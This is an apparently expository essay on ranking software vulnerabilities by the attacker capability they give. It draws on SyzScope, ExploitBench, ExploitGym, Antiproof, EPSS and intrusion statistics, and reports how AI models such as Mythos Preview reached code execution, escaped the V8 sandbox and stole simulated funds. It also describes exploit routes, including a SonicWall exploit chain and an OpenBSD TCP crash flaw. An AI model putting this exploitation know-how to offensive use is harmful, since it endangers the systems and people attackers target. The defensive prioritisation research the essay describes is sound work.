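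Unlike AddressSanitizer, this oracle depends on assumptions about which inputs the attacker controls. It still requires none about what the attacker wants. Running commands is normal for a program, and some packages exist for that purpose. It is a flaw only if the text comes from someone who shouldn't be able to run commands. If only the hotel's own technicians can supply the address, the package gives them no ability they didn't already have.

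In their system Antiproof, Shakevsky and colleagues detect path traversal and similar flaws by putting a random secret in a file that an outsider should not be able to read. If an attacking program with only network access to the target returns the secret, it must have read the file, since the chance of guessing the secret is negligible. For login flaws, a relay in front of the protected pages returns a secret whenever a request gets through without a valid login. The researchers also add assertions, statements of what must always be true, to the target's code. The target crashes if an assertion is false, so a logic flaw produces the same kind of signal as a memory error.

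Each of these methods requires someone to state what is forbidden:

| Detector | What it treats as a violation | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Use of memory outside a live object | Nothing for the particular program |
| Command-injection oracle | Outside text runs as a command | Which inputs outsiders control, and which functions are dangerous |
| Planted file | An outsider obtains the secret | Which files are off limits |
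| Login relay | A request reaches a protected page without a login | Which pages need a login |
| Assertion | The stated condition is false | The condition itself |

Shakevsky and colleagues found that the systems they tested had no precise statement of who should be allowed to do what. They had AI agents infer these rules from official documentation, then reviewed the test environments and oracles by hand. This review takes much less work than reviewing every suspected flaw, because one oracle can cover many flaws. However, a mistake in an oracle or in the inferred rules could affect every result that depends on it.

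People who know a program well can also get the rule wrong. The developers of telnetd responded to CVE-2026-24061 by restricting what an outsider could send, but a new vulnerability that got around the restriction, CVE-2026-28372, became public four weeks later. An assertion that copied the restriction would have missed the new vulnerability too.

Harbour Hotels could use a planted secret to find the flaw that lets one guest open another guest's booking. It would create an imaginary guest with a random name, log in as someone else and check whether any page shows that name. But the hotel would have to decide who may see a booking, since a travel agent might have good reason to open dozens of guests' bookings. The refund form that accepts any amount is a harder flaw to detect. Exploiting it breaks no memory rule, runs no commands and reveals no secrets, and the fraudulent guest may be properly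 logged in. A detector could catch it only if someone at the hotel had first specified that a refund must not exceed the price the guest paid.

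## From a crash to a demonstrated capability

A sanitizer report shows that a program broke a rule, but not what an attacker would gain from it. Linux developers get too many reports to work that out by hand for each one. In *SyzScope*, Zou, Li and colleagues count more than 4,000 bugs that syzbot, Google's service for continuously fuzzing the Linux kernel, had reported by June 2021. syzbot was finding a new bug in less than half a day, while developers took 51 days on average to fix one.

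With such a backlog, developers have to decide which crashes matter most. They can use the crash report to estimate what an attacker could gain, or run a capability check, which tests whether an attacker gained a named ability.

### Severity from the crash report

ClusterFuzz, the system that fuzzes Chrome, estimates a bug's severity from the type of crash and whether the crash happened in a sandboxed process (Taylor, 2019). A use-after-free bug is rated High in a renderer and Critical in the browser process, which has no sandbox to limit the damage. ClusterFuzz's *Glossary* lists other crash types that may be security flaws, such as overrunning a block of memory or freeing the same block twice.

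The rule draws on what attackers have managed to do, though it doesn't depend on what an attacker wants. Taylor tells engineers to trust the ratings because they reflect real-world exploitability, and mentions that even a one-byte overflow has led to code execution.

Chromium's guidelines treat a read error in an AddressSanitizer report as a write error unless the read is small. They rate an uncontrolled read of a single byte as Low severity, and a read of 16 or more bytes from the browser process as High if an attacker in a renderer can control it. AddressSanitizer also reports whether MiraclePtr, Chrome's protection against use-after-free bugs, covered the memory involved. If it did, Chromium no longer considers the bug a security issue.

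syzbot has a similar rule for the kernel. syzkaller's *Bugs scoring*, a document for the fuzzer that syzbot runs, ranks bugs by the title of the crash report. Writes rank above reads, and both rank above bugs that only make the system hang or crash, because a reboot usually ends the harm. The order rests on which kinds of bug have "historically" had more impact.

Rules based on crash types can overrate a flaw. Friesenhahn (2019), in *Thousands of vulnerabilities, almost no CVEs*, quotes a complaint that OSS-Fuzz would label a one-byte read a "heap overflow", although such a read is unlikely to do harm. Another participant in the discussion replied that the reports contain enough information for a finer score, including the size of the access and whether it was a read or a write, but that OSS-Fuzz deliberately didn't calculate one.

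### Read errors that also allow writes

The label can also be too mild, as it was for the 2024 kernel flaw that looked like a read error. Fuzzers normally stop the program at the first error, but a more harmful access may come later in the same run, or only after another request to the kernel.

Zou and colleagues searched for these later effects. They called an effect high-risk if the kernel wrote to memory it shouldn't, freed memory it shouldn't, or called a function whose address came from memory that an attacker might control. Everything else was low-risk, including read errors, warnings and plain crashes. They started from 3,267 low-risk reports, which came down to 1,170 valid bugs. Their system, SyzScope, examined each bug in up to three steps:

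1. If the bug already had a fix, SyzScope fuzzed the kernel for up to three hours, starting from the input that had caused the original crash. It skipped this step for unfixed bugs, because without a fix it could not confirm that a new effect came from the same bug.
2. It searched the kernel's code for high-risk operations that the bug might reach.
3. It treated the memory an attacker could control as unknown values, and calculated whether any choice of values would make the kernel carry out those operations.

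SyzScope found high-risk effects in 183 of the 1,170 bugs, or about 16%. Of these, 173 allowed a write and 42 allowed an attacker to influence which function the kernel called. The original label made a large difference:

| Original label | Bugs | High-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read error | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Warning, failed internal check or other crash | 883 | 46 | 5% |

A rule that puts writes above reads would therefore have ranked almost half of the read errors too low. The true share may be higher, because SyzScope can miss effects that depend on precise timing or take too long to calculate.

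One of these bugs was in the kernel's code for managing network traffic. The sanitizer stopped the kernel when this code read past the end of an array. If the kernel had continued, the code could have written to an address taken from the misread data and then called a function through that data. Zou and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could redirect the kernel this way. Nobody seems to have noticed this at the time. The developers took almost four months to fix the bug, and it never received a CVE number, the public identifier that other vendors use to track vulnerabilities.

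Labels seem to influence how soon developers act. Linux developers took 29 days on average to attempt a fix for a write outside a block of memory, but 89 days for a read. syzbot had also reported CVE-2019-2215, a flaw that can give an attacker root on most Android devices. Linux developers fixed it in 52 days, but the fix took over a year to reach Android because nobody had recognised the flaw's impact. Google began to realise how serious it was only after catching attackers using it.

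*ExploitGym* describes a bug with an even milder symptom. ClusterFuzz found a V8 bug that crashed only the debug build, which has extra internal checks, while the ordinary build reported a harmless error. The AI model GPT-5.4 still turned the bug into code execution, though only with several of Chrome's defences switched off. Chromium allows for such cases by rating failures of V8's debug-only correctness checks as High.

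### Five exploits from 5,000 bugs

A bug can have a high-risk effect without being exploitable, and the SyzScope team did not claim that all 183 bugs were exploitable. Zou, Hao and colleagues later counted only 5 bugs with real-world exploits among 5,000 that syzbot had found, although assessment tools had rated hundreds as high-risk.

The tools had tested upstream Linux, the version that developers work on. Most people run a distribution such as Ubuntu or Fedora, whose kernel may differ in version and settings. The researchers tried 230 bugs on 43 distributions. On average, they could reproduce 19.1% of the bugs on each distribution when the test program ran as root, but only 0.9% when it ran as an ordinary user. The second figure is more relevant to privilege escalation, because an attacker with root already has most of what escalation would provide.

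Some of these failures occurred because the test programs were written for upstream Linux. SyzBridge, the team's system for adapting these programs to each distribution, raised the two rates by 61% and 1,300%. Together with SyzScope, it identified 53 bugs likely to be exploitable on distributions. The team then wrote working exploits for five bugs that were not publicly known to be exploitable.

The count of five real exploits therefore understates how many bugs attackers could use. The figure of 53 is a better guide, but it relies on SyzScope's definition of high risk, which excludes attacks that only crash the machine.

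### Sixteen flags in five tiers

ExploitBench requires a demonstration of each capability. Lee and Brumley gave AI agents 41 known V8 flaws, along with the code changes that had fixed them, and tested how much control the agents could gain from each flaw. They record 16 capabilities as "flags". The last two columns show the number of flaws for which a model earned at least one flag in the tier, with up to 300 turns per attempt and three attempts per flaw:

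| Tier | What the agent has to demonstrate | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the faulty function; run the faulty lines | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Make the faulty and fixed versions behave differently; trigger AddressSanitizer; cause a crash | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | Find an object's address; forge an object; read inside the V8 sandbox; write inside it | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | Locate the program, a system library or the stack in memory; read outside the sandbox; write outside it | 21 | 2 |
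| 1 | Choose the next instruction; run chosen code | 18 | 1 |

Most of the checks in the top three tiers are random challenges, like the secret that an exploit has to read from outside the sandbox. To test whether an agent can find an object's address, the grader creates a new object and compares the agent's answer with the true address. To test code execution, it generates a random name that the attacker's code must give to the program's main thread, which JavaScript has no way to do.

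Each submission runs three times, with new challenges and a different memory layout each time, and has to pass all three runs. Agents submitted 429 exploits with a hard-coded address, and none received credit. Lee and Brumley point out that such checks also suit training AI models, because the same submission always gets the same result under the same random settings.

Apple's Target Flags count a jump to a chosen address as proof of code execution, but ExploitBench has separate flags for the jump and for running code. GPT-5.5's best attempt earned the jump flag and every other flag except code execution. The model reached code execution on the same flaw in a separate trial that used Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. No other publicly available model reached code execution on any flaw in the May 2026 results.

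Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 when it includes trials in which the test software prompted the model to keep working.

ExploitBench also suggests that crashes are a poor guide to some kinds of flaw. Bugs in the compilers V8 uses to speed up JavaScript rarely cause a crash, because producing the wrong instructions does not itself break any memory rule. Mythos Preview still reached code execution through three such bugs.

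The tiers put the capabilities in order, but ExploitBench also reports the average number of flags each model earns, which weights every flag equally. A model earns three flags for locating three regions of memory but only one for being able to write anywhere. The same effect favored the water company's controller flaw when an engineer split one aim into five. Code execution is an exception because it automatically earns all 16 flags. This rule assumes that code execution dominates the other capabilities, which is reasonable within a single program.

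### Why a failed check proves little

The results depend on the model as well as the flaw. If a defender had ranked the 41 flaws by what GPT-5.5 could demonstrate, the V8 sandbox would have appeared to contain 39 of them. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox with 21.

Human experts can underestimate a flaw too. Lee and the developer of an existing exploit had discussed one way to exploit a V8 flaw but dismissed it as too complex to work reliably. Mythos Preview used the technique successfully, although no public information described it.

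An agent may also give up too soon. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns on ExploitBench. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, MiMo-V2.6-Pro earned 32.4% of the flags when it could stop at any time. It earned 67.0% when the software kept restarting it from a summary of its work and recorded as unproven any claim that a capability was impossible. GPT-5.5 had earned 58.6% on the same flaws, but with only 300 turns.

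Kang and colleagues also looked at cases where a model judged a capability impossible and the software told it to continue. MiMo later demonstrated the capability in 13.7% of these cases, and the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 10.6%. Passing a check is therefore a good reason to raise a flaw's rank, but failing one is a weak reason to lower it.

Lee and Brumley suggest that defenders could use the ladder to decide which reports to handle first. A flaw that an AI agent takes to Tier 2 would have priority over one that the same agent can only use to cause a crash in the same number of turns. The ranking would then depend on the ability of the best available model, so defenders would have to repeat the tests as models improve.

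### How few crashes reach the top

Anthropic's own five-tier ladder runs from basic crashes at tier 1 to complete control over which instructions a program runs next at tier 5. Carlini and colleagues used it to grade the worst crash each model could produce when run once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. Fewer than 2% of Mythos Preview's crashes gave complete control, so a list ordered only by whether a program crashed would have hidden those ten very serious flaws among about 600 others.

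Anthropic relied on the model's severity ratings for its vulnerability reports. Professional reviewers gave the same rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked, and were within one level in 98%. This agreement shows that the model rates flaws much as human experts do, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstrated capability.

*ExploitGym* tests a larger collection of 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to run code it has no permission to run. With defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers restored the standard defences and repeated the successful tasks, the totals fell to 45 and 21. A defender who assesses flaws with the usual defences switched off could therefore rank many of them too high.

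Both models also captured many secrets through a different flaw from the one they had been given. This hardly matters to a defender who wants to know whether an attacker can take over a machine, but in a ranking, the given flaw would get credit for an exploit that used another. *ExploitGym* therefore uses a second AI agent to judge which flaw each exploit used.

In V8, the models more often exploited flaws that people had reported than flaws that ClusterFuzz had found. *ExploitGym* attributes this to the fuzzer's crashes often being shallow or less directly exploitable.

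### Proof of vulnerability and proof of exploitability

Antiproof, which plants secrets in forbidden files, separates proofs of vulnerability from proofs of exploitability. Shakevsky and colleagues define a proof of vulnerability as an executable test that shows a program violating a security property in isolation. A proof of exploitability has to show an attacker gaining a capability against the whole system as people would run it.

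A flaw can pass the first test and fail the second because the isolated test ran with more privileges than an attacker would have, another defence blocks the attack, or the flaw does too little by itself. Antiproof accepts proof of six capabilities: running code, reading a file, writing a file, getting past a login, making the server send a request on the attacker's behalf, and stopping the service.

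Shakevsky and colleagues scanned 50 widely used open-source projects. Antiproof found 17,574 possible flaws, and produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 proofs of exploitability. The proportions varied greatly between projects:

| Project | What it is | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Operating system | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD | Operating system | 180 | 3 |
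| vLLM | Software for running AI models | 56 | 49 |
| QEMU | Emulator for whole computers | 36 | 0 |
| Tomcat | Web server | 34 | 32 |

A defender who ranked projects by proofs of vulnerability would put FreeBSD far above Tomcat, but using proofs of exploitability would reverse the order. FreeBSD's low exploitability figure doesn't show that its other 177 flaws are harmless. Antiproof's AI agents may have failed to find an attack or refused to attempt one, and some harms may not fit any of the six capabilities.

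The researchers had time to select only 100 of the findings for manual review and disclosure. When they published their results in July 2026, they had received 12 CVE numbers, including some for flaws that let an attacker run code on systems for training and running AI models.

### Whose capabilities count

Somebody has to choose the capabilities for every test of this kind, and the choices differ:

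| Ability | SyzScope | ExploitBench | *ExploitGym* | Antiproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run chosen code or redirect the program | High-risk | Tier 1 | The only success | Counts |
| Write to memory or files | High-risk | Tiers 2 and 3 | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Read memory or files | Low-risk | Tiers 2 and 3 | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Get past a login | Not tested | Not tested | Doesn't count | Counts |
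| Crash the program | Low-risk | Tier 4 | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Keep access after a restart | Not tested | Not tested | Doesn't count | Not tested |

The treatment of crashes varies the most. Chromium generally doesn't count a bug as a security bug if it only lets a web page make the browser stop working, whereas Antiproof treats stopping a service as a capability in its own right. Both choices make sense for the software concerned, because a user can reopen a browser in seconds but a stopped server may affect thousands of people.

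These tests cover code execution best of the four capabilities in premise 2. *ExploitGym*'s kernel tasks also require privilege escalation. None of the tests has a separate check for key material, although a check for reading files would detect the theft of a password kept in a file. None of them covers persistence. Lee and Brumley explicitly leave out both persistence and whether an exploit works reliably outside the test environment.

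Even "code execution" can mean different things. *ExploitGym* accepts any method an agent uses to run a protected helper program that reveals the secret. ExploitBench requires the attacker's own instructions to run on V8's main thread, so it rejects an exploit that only starts an existing program. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that the *ExploitGym* test is better for counting how many flaws allow any kind of code execution, while the ExploitBench test is better for measuring how close an attacker is to taking over a real browser.

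Shakevsky and colleagues found that Antiproof covers nine of the ten types of weakness on a list of those that attackers exploited most. The exception is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website run the attacker's script in other visitors' browsers. Antiproof can't yet test what happens in a visitor's browser, so it doesn't prove that these flaws are exploitable, however often attackers use them.

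At Harbour Hotels, the six checks would recognise a working exploit for the picture bug but would probably miss the booking and refund flaws, which a logged-in guest can exploit through the website's ordinary pages.

Some tests can measure an attacker's goal directly. Cheng and colleagues used SCONE-bench to test AI models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The score is the amount a model steals in a simulation, converted into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Across 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. This works because a smart contract records how much money it holds, whereas the hotel's server doesn't record what its guest list is worth. The score also only fits attackers who want to steal money. A flaw that let someone permanently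 lock the owners out of their money would score nothing.

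## Whether attackers use what the ranking puts first

SCONE-bench simulates attackers with one aim. Premise 4 is that the technical order of capabilities approximates their value to real attackers, who have many aims. Records of past attacks are the obvious way to test this premise, though they show only which capabilities attackers used, not how valuable those capabilities were to them.

### What attackers did with software flaws

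The 90 zero-days that Google tracked in 2025 fit the ranking fairly well, since attackers used them mainly for remote code execution and then for privilege escalation. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack that followed this order closely against a SonicWall appliance, which gives employees remote access to a company's network. If the attacker had no login, the exploit first obtained a session for the built-in administrator of the web interface. It then sent a malicious object that made the appliance run the attacker's commands. Those commands ran under an account with limited rights, so the exploit used a zero-day in another service to become root.

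Some attackers have no reason to go that far. Charrier and colleagues also examined malicious image files that exploited a flaw in Samsung's image-reading software, though they have not confirmed that the flaw was a zero-day. It let the attacker run code inside a Samsung service that scans the phone's pictures. That service could already open every image and video in the phone's media library, so a spy who wanted photos did not need higher privileges.

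Memory errors accounted for roughly 35% of the 2025 zero-days. The rest included command injection, login bypasses, and designs that were insecure even when the software worked as intended. A ranking built only from AddressSanitizer crashes would have missed most of that year's zero-days.

Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) covers a wider set of 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, many of them years old. Remote code execution was again the most common of the effects it counts, with 82 flaws, followed by privilege escalation with 27 and denial of service with 6. At least 100 of the flaws had none of these effects.

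Recorded Future, which sells information about threats, also found attackers repeating the same steps after different break-ins. In one campaign, attackers exploited 13 flaws but used the same six tools. A ransomware group exploited ten flaws and then stole passwords, ran programs on other machines, copied data out and encrypted files. This supports premise 1, that attackers share intermediate needs. Recorded Future had mapped the use of 114 flaws to ATT&CK, and 39 of them involved gathering information about the victim's system, which is another reason to add reconnaissance to the short list of capabilities.

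However, these counts can't show that attackers prefer code execution. If most known flaws allowed code execution, attackers who picked flaws at random would also use it most often.

### Exploited flaws compared with all known flaws

Testing whether attackers prefer certain flaws requires comparing the flaws they used with those they could have used. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in attacks with the 49,599 flaws in the US database. The version of CVSS then in use rated each loss as none, partial or complete. Of the exploited flaws, 79% were rated as causing at least a partial loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 58% of all flaws.

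Their percentages imply roughly these exploitation rates:

| Loss of confidentiality and integrity | Known flaws | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete | 10,000 | 659 | 6.6% |
| Both partial | 18,800 | 355 | 1.9% |
| Confidentiality only | 5,700 | 104 | 1.8% |
| Integrity only | 8,300 | 59 | 0.7% |
| Neither | 6,800 | 100 | 1.5% |

Nearly all the exploited flaws in the top row also caused a complete loss of availability, so they gave the attacker something close to full control. Such flaws were about two and a half times as likely as the average flaw to appear in Symantec's records. This supports premise 4, but as far as Symantec could tell, more than 90% of them were never exploited.

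The low rate for integrity-only flaws is weaker evidence, because antivirus software looks for malicious programs and a guest can submit a false refund through an ordinary web form without one. Allodi and Massacci also warn that their results don't extend to targeted attacks, which are less likely to appear in a general antivirus company's records.

### Efficiency and coverage

A defender needs to know how well a ranking selects flaws to repair. Researchers use two measures:

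- Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the ranking flagged.

Suppose Harbour Hotels has 1,000 known flaws in its software, and attackers will exploit 50 of them. The company repairs the top 100 on its list, which include 20 of the 50. Its efficiency is 20/100, or 20%, and its coverage is 20/50, or 40%. If it had picked 100 flaws at random, it would have repaired about five of the 50, for an efficiency of 5% and a coverage of 10%. The company could reach 100% coverage by repairing everything, but its efficiency would fall to 5%.

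In Allodi and Massacci's data, a rule of repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more has a coverage of 48% and an efficiency of about 9%, compared with an efficiency of 2.6% for random choice. In a comparison that controlled for the kinds of loss a flaw caused, attackers had exploited 5% of the flaws with medium or high scores and 1.4% of those with low scores. Allodi and Massacci concluded that the score alone is a poor guide to repairs.

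Whether criminals were already selling an attack was a much better guide. Of the 114 flaws in exploit kits, which are ready-made packages for attacking people who visit a web page, about 76% appeared in Symantec's records. But a purely technical ranking would not use this information, because it describes attackers' behaviour.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, systematically uses such information to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of EPSS, a machine-learning model trained on records of attempted attacks. The model uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, including the CVSS answers, the software's maker, whether anyone has published exploit code, and how often people mention the flaw on Twitter.

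Jacobs and colleagues tested several rules against the attempts that sensors detected in December 2022:

| Flaws to repair | Share of all flaws | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that need no existing account | 70% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| All that allow code execution | 17% | 11.4% | 48% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Highest EPSS scores | 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |

The code-execution rule is the most direct test in these data of ranking without knowing the attacker's goal. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all known flaws that month, so flaws that allowed code execution were almost three times as likely as average to be targeted. This one-question rule also did better than CVSS, which combines eight answers, though it took only slightly more work. The rule is therefore useful, but a defender who relied on it alone would have missed just over half of the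 flaws that attackers tried to exploit.

A defender using EPSS repaired nearly twice as many of those flaws with slightly fewer repairs in total. To reach 82% coverage, a defender had to repair about 110,000 flaws using CVSS, but fewer than 14,000 using EPSS. EPSS doesn't model attackers' goals either, but it is trained on data about their past behavior.

### The limits of exploit prediction

A later test was much less favourable to EPSS. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, August 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only 13 of the flaws were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

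CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7, so its coverage was 92%. It also gave such scores to more than half of the 600, so its efficiency was below 4%. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability below 0.1 and only one a probability above 0.7. It had not yet scored the other three.

Koscinski and colleagues then examined all 1,226 flaws in KEV at the time. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS probability of 0.5 in the monthly scores, and 22.4% had never had a score. EPSS therefore seldom gives a confident early warning, and it can't warn of attacks on undisclosed flaws (zero-days).

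But 0.5 is a high threshold for judging a ranking. In the 2023 test, a defender could reach 82% coverage by repairing every flaw that scored above 0.088. Most flaws score far lower than that, so one with a score of 0.2 would rank near the top even though its estimated chance of being attacked in the next month is only 20%. The nine Microsoft flaws that scored below 0.1 are a more serious failure, though 13 cases from one company are too few to measure how often such failures happen.

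The two studies also defined exploitation differently. Jacobs and colleagues counted any attempt that a sensor detected, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw, and found attempts against almost 8,000 flaws in one month. KEV requires credible evidence of exploitation. It held only 1,513 flaws in February 2026, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026). A similar list from VulnCheck held 4,599. A ranking's efficiency could look several times higher or lower depending on which list a researcher chose.

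The fifth version of EPSS added a measure, developed by Akhoundali and colleagues, of how popular a flaw's exploit code is on the code-sharing site GitHub. This gives EPSS more information about what people do with flaws, rather than what the flaws allow.

### Attackers who don't need a software flaw

All these tests start from a list of software flaws, but many attackers get in without one. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) gives the ways attackers entered customers' systems on Google's cloud service in the first half of 2025, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives the figures for the second half:

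| How attackers first got in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing passwords and other credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Wrongly configured systems | 29.4% | 21% |
| Software flaws of all kinds | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Remote code execution alone | 2.9% | 13.6% |

In Google Cloud's figures for the first half of the year, attackers were 16 times as likely to get in through a weak or missing credential as through remote code execution. Leaked credentials accounted for another 2.9% of intrusions. By the second half, software flaws had become the most common way in. Google Cloud cautions that both sets of figures may not represent all its customers.

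The 2026 edition also includes figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, for intrusions involving any major cloud provider or online business software. In the same six months, software flaws accounted for only 2% of these cases, while identity problems, such as stolen credentials and deceived employees, accounted for 83%. Attackers used voice phishing in 17% of cases, for example by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who needed a new password.

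The two samples probably contain different kinds of attack. Google Cloud's figures include automated attacks on unpatched servers, some by criminals who wanted only to mine cryptocurrency. Mandiant's figures come from its incident investigations and threat-detection work, where most of the attackers wanted data.

Broader samples fall in between. The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Security Point Break (2026) puts the shares at 31% for flaws, up from 20%, and 13% for credentials, though part of the fall in credentials came from a change in how Verizon classifies cases.

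In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that software flaws accounted for a similar 32% of break-ins across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, followed by voice phishing at 11%. In the cloud cases alone, flaws accounted for 6% and voice phishing for 23%, according to SecurityWeek. In both broad samples, about two thirds of break-ins began without a software flaw.

These figures show that a ranking of software flaws covers only part of what attackers use. A caller can trick a help-desk worker without exploiting a flaw in any program, so a bug-finder would never list that risk. The figures are still consistent with the short list of capabilities. Stolen passwords are key material, and an attacker who logs in may go on to run code or gain privileges, which figures on initial access don't cover.

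### Attacks missing from the records

Zero-day counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and noticing is easier on some devices than on others. Routers and security appliances usually can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low. They attribute the fall in browser flaws, to less than 10% of the 2025 total, partly to better defences, but also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding.

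Each flaw counts as a separate zero-day, so an attack on a phone that needs three flaws adds three to the total. Researchers recovered more complete chains of flaws in 2025 than in earlier years, which raised the mobile total. This could also raise the share for privilege escalation, because attackers often use the later flaws in a chain to gain more privileges.

The sensors behind EPSS have a related bias. They mostly monitor public-facing networks and detect only attacks that have a written signature. Jacobs and colleagues say the sensors are poorly suited to detecting attacks on industrial control systems and medical devices. An attack using the water company's controller flaw might leave no trace in these data, so the flaw's absence would be weak evidence that no attacker wanted it.

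Even a complete record would cover only the attackers active at the time. Mandiant classed 55% of the groups it observed in 2024 as financially motivated and 41% in 2025, while the share of espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%. Kutscher reports that criminals aimed for immediate impact, while spies tried to stay hidden for as long as possible. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122. A larger share of spies among attackers would therefore make persistence more valuable on average, even if no software changed.

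AI may change the mix of attacks further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Records from 2025 mostly show the choices of attackers who needed more time and money to write an exploit.

### Widely used and valuable

How often attackers use a capability is a poor measure of its value, because use also depends on how easy the capability is to get. In Google Cloud's figures, remote code execution rose from 2.9% of break-ins to 13.6% in six months. Running code on a server can't have become almost five times as useful to attackers in that time, but it did become easier. In December 2025, a flaw called React2Shell became public in a popular framework for building websites, and within about 48 hours attackers were using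 it to install cryptocurrency miners. Google Cloud also suggests that its stronger protections for credentials had made the older route of breaking in through credentials harder.

Allodi and Massacci found a pattern that helps to separate ease from value. They divided flaws by how complex they were to exploit and by CVSS's estimate of the damage. Their figures imply these exploitation rates:

| Difficulty | Low impact | High impact |
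|---|---|---|
| Easy to exploit | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Moderately difficult | 0.4% | 10.9% |

Attackers were only about twice as likely to exploit an easy flaw if it had high impact, but about 26 times as likely to exploit a moderately difficult flaw if it had high impact. Allodi and Massacci argue that attackers put in extra effort only when the reward justifies it, but will use an easy flaw whatever its impact. Exploit kits probably strengthen the pattern, since more than half of the flaws in them were moderately difficult and had high impact.

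An expensive attack is better evidence of value than a cheap one. A spyware company that spends millions of dollars on a chain of exploits presumably expects the result to be worth more than that. A criminal who tries a copied public exploit on every server on the internet may expect very little from each attempt. The zero-day records are a small and biased sample, but because zero-day attacks tend to be expensive, they are better evidence of value than the much larger counts of attempted attacks.

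Suppose a criminal uses one flaw to mine cryptocurrency on 10,000 small websites and earns $3 from each, or $30,000 in total. A spy uses another flaw once, to copy a ministry's email, and would have paid $5 million for the flaw, over 160 times as much. EPSS would probably rank the first flaw higher because it appears in more attacks, which would help the owner of a small website but mislead the ministry.

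Some attackers seem to value access without pursuing a final aim themselves. Kutscher describes groups that specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others, who carry out the ransomware attack. In 2025, 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases began with such a break-in, up from 15% in 2024. The median time before the handover was 22 seconds, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The first group values a foothold because others want it, so its value still depends on the recipients' goal, which in these cases was a ransom.

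## Sabotage: when the aim is damage, not access

A ransomware gang damages a company's systems to get paid, but a saboteur wants the damage itself. Sabotage is an attack whose purpose is to stop, destroy or damage something, so access matters only as a means. How much access a saboteur needs depends on what they want to damage:

| Aim | What the saboteur usually needs | How well a ranking by capability fits |
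|---|---|---|
| Stop a service | A way to send it a harmful message | Poorly |
| Wipe data | Administrator control, and often the backup password | Well |
| Damage a physical process | Access to the controllers, and knowledge of the process | Partly |

### Crashing a machine without entering it

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in it. The flaw let anyone remotely crash an OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, the protocol behind most web pages and email.

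TCP numbers the bytes that one machine sends to another, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. Since 1998, OpenBSD has also accepted acknowledgements of separate ranges, such as bytes 1–10 and 15–20. The sender keeps a list of the gaps between them, in this case bytes 11–14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes any gap that the acknowledgement fills, and if it reveals a new gap, adds that to the end of the list.

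The kernel crashes when a single acknowledgement deletes the only hole in the list and also adds a new one. The deletion empties the list, so the kernel tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists. This looks impossible, because the acknowledged range would have to start at or before the start of the hole and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far.

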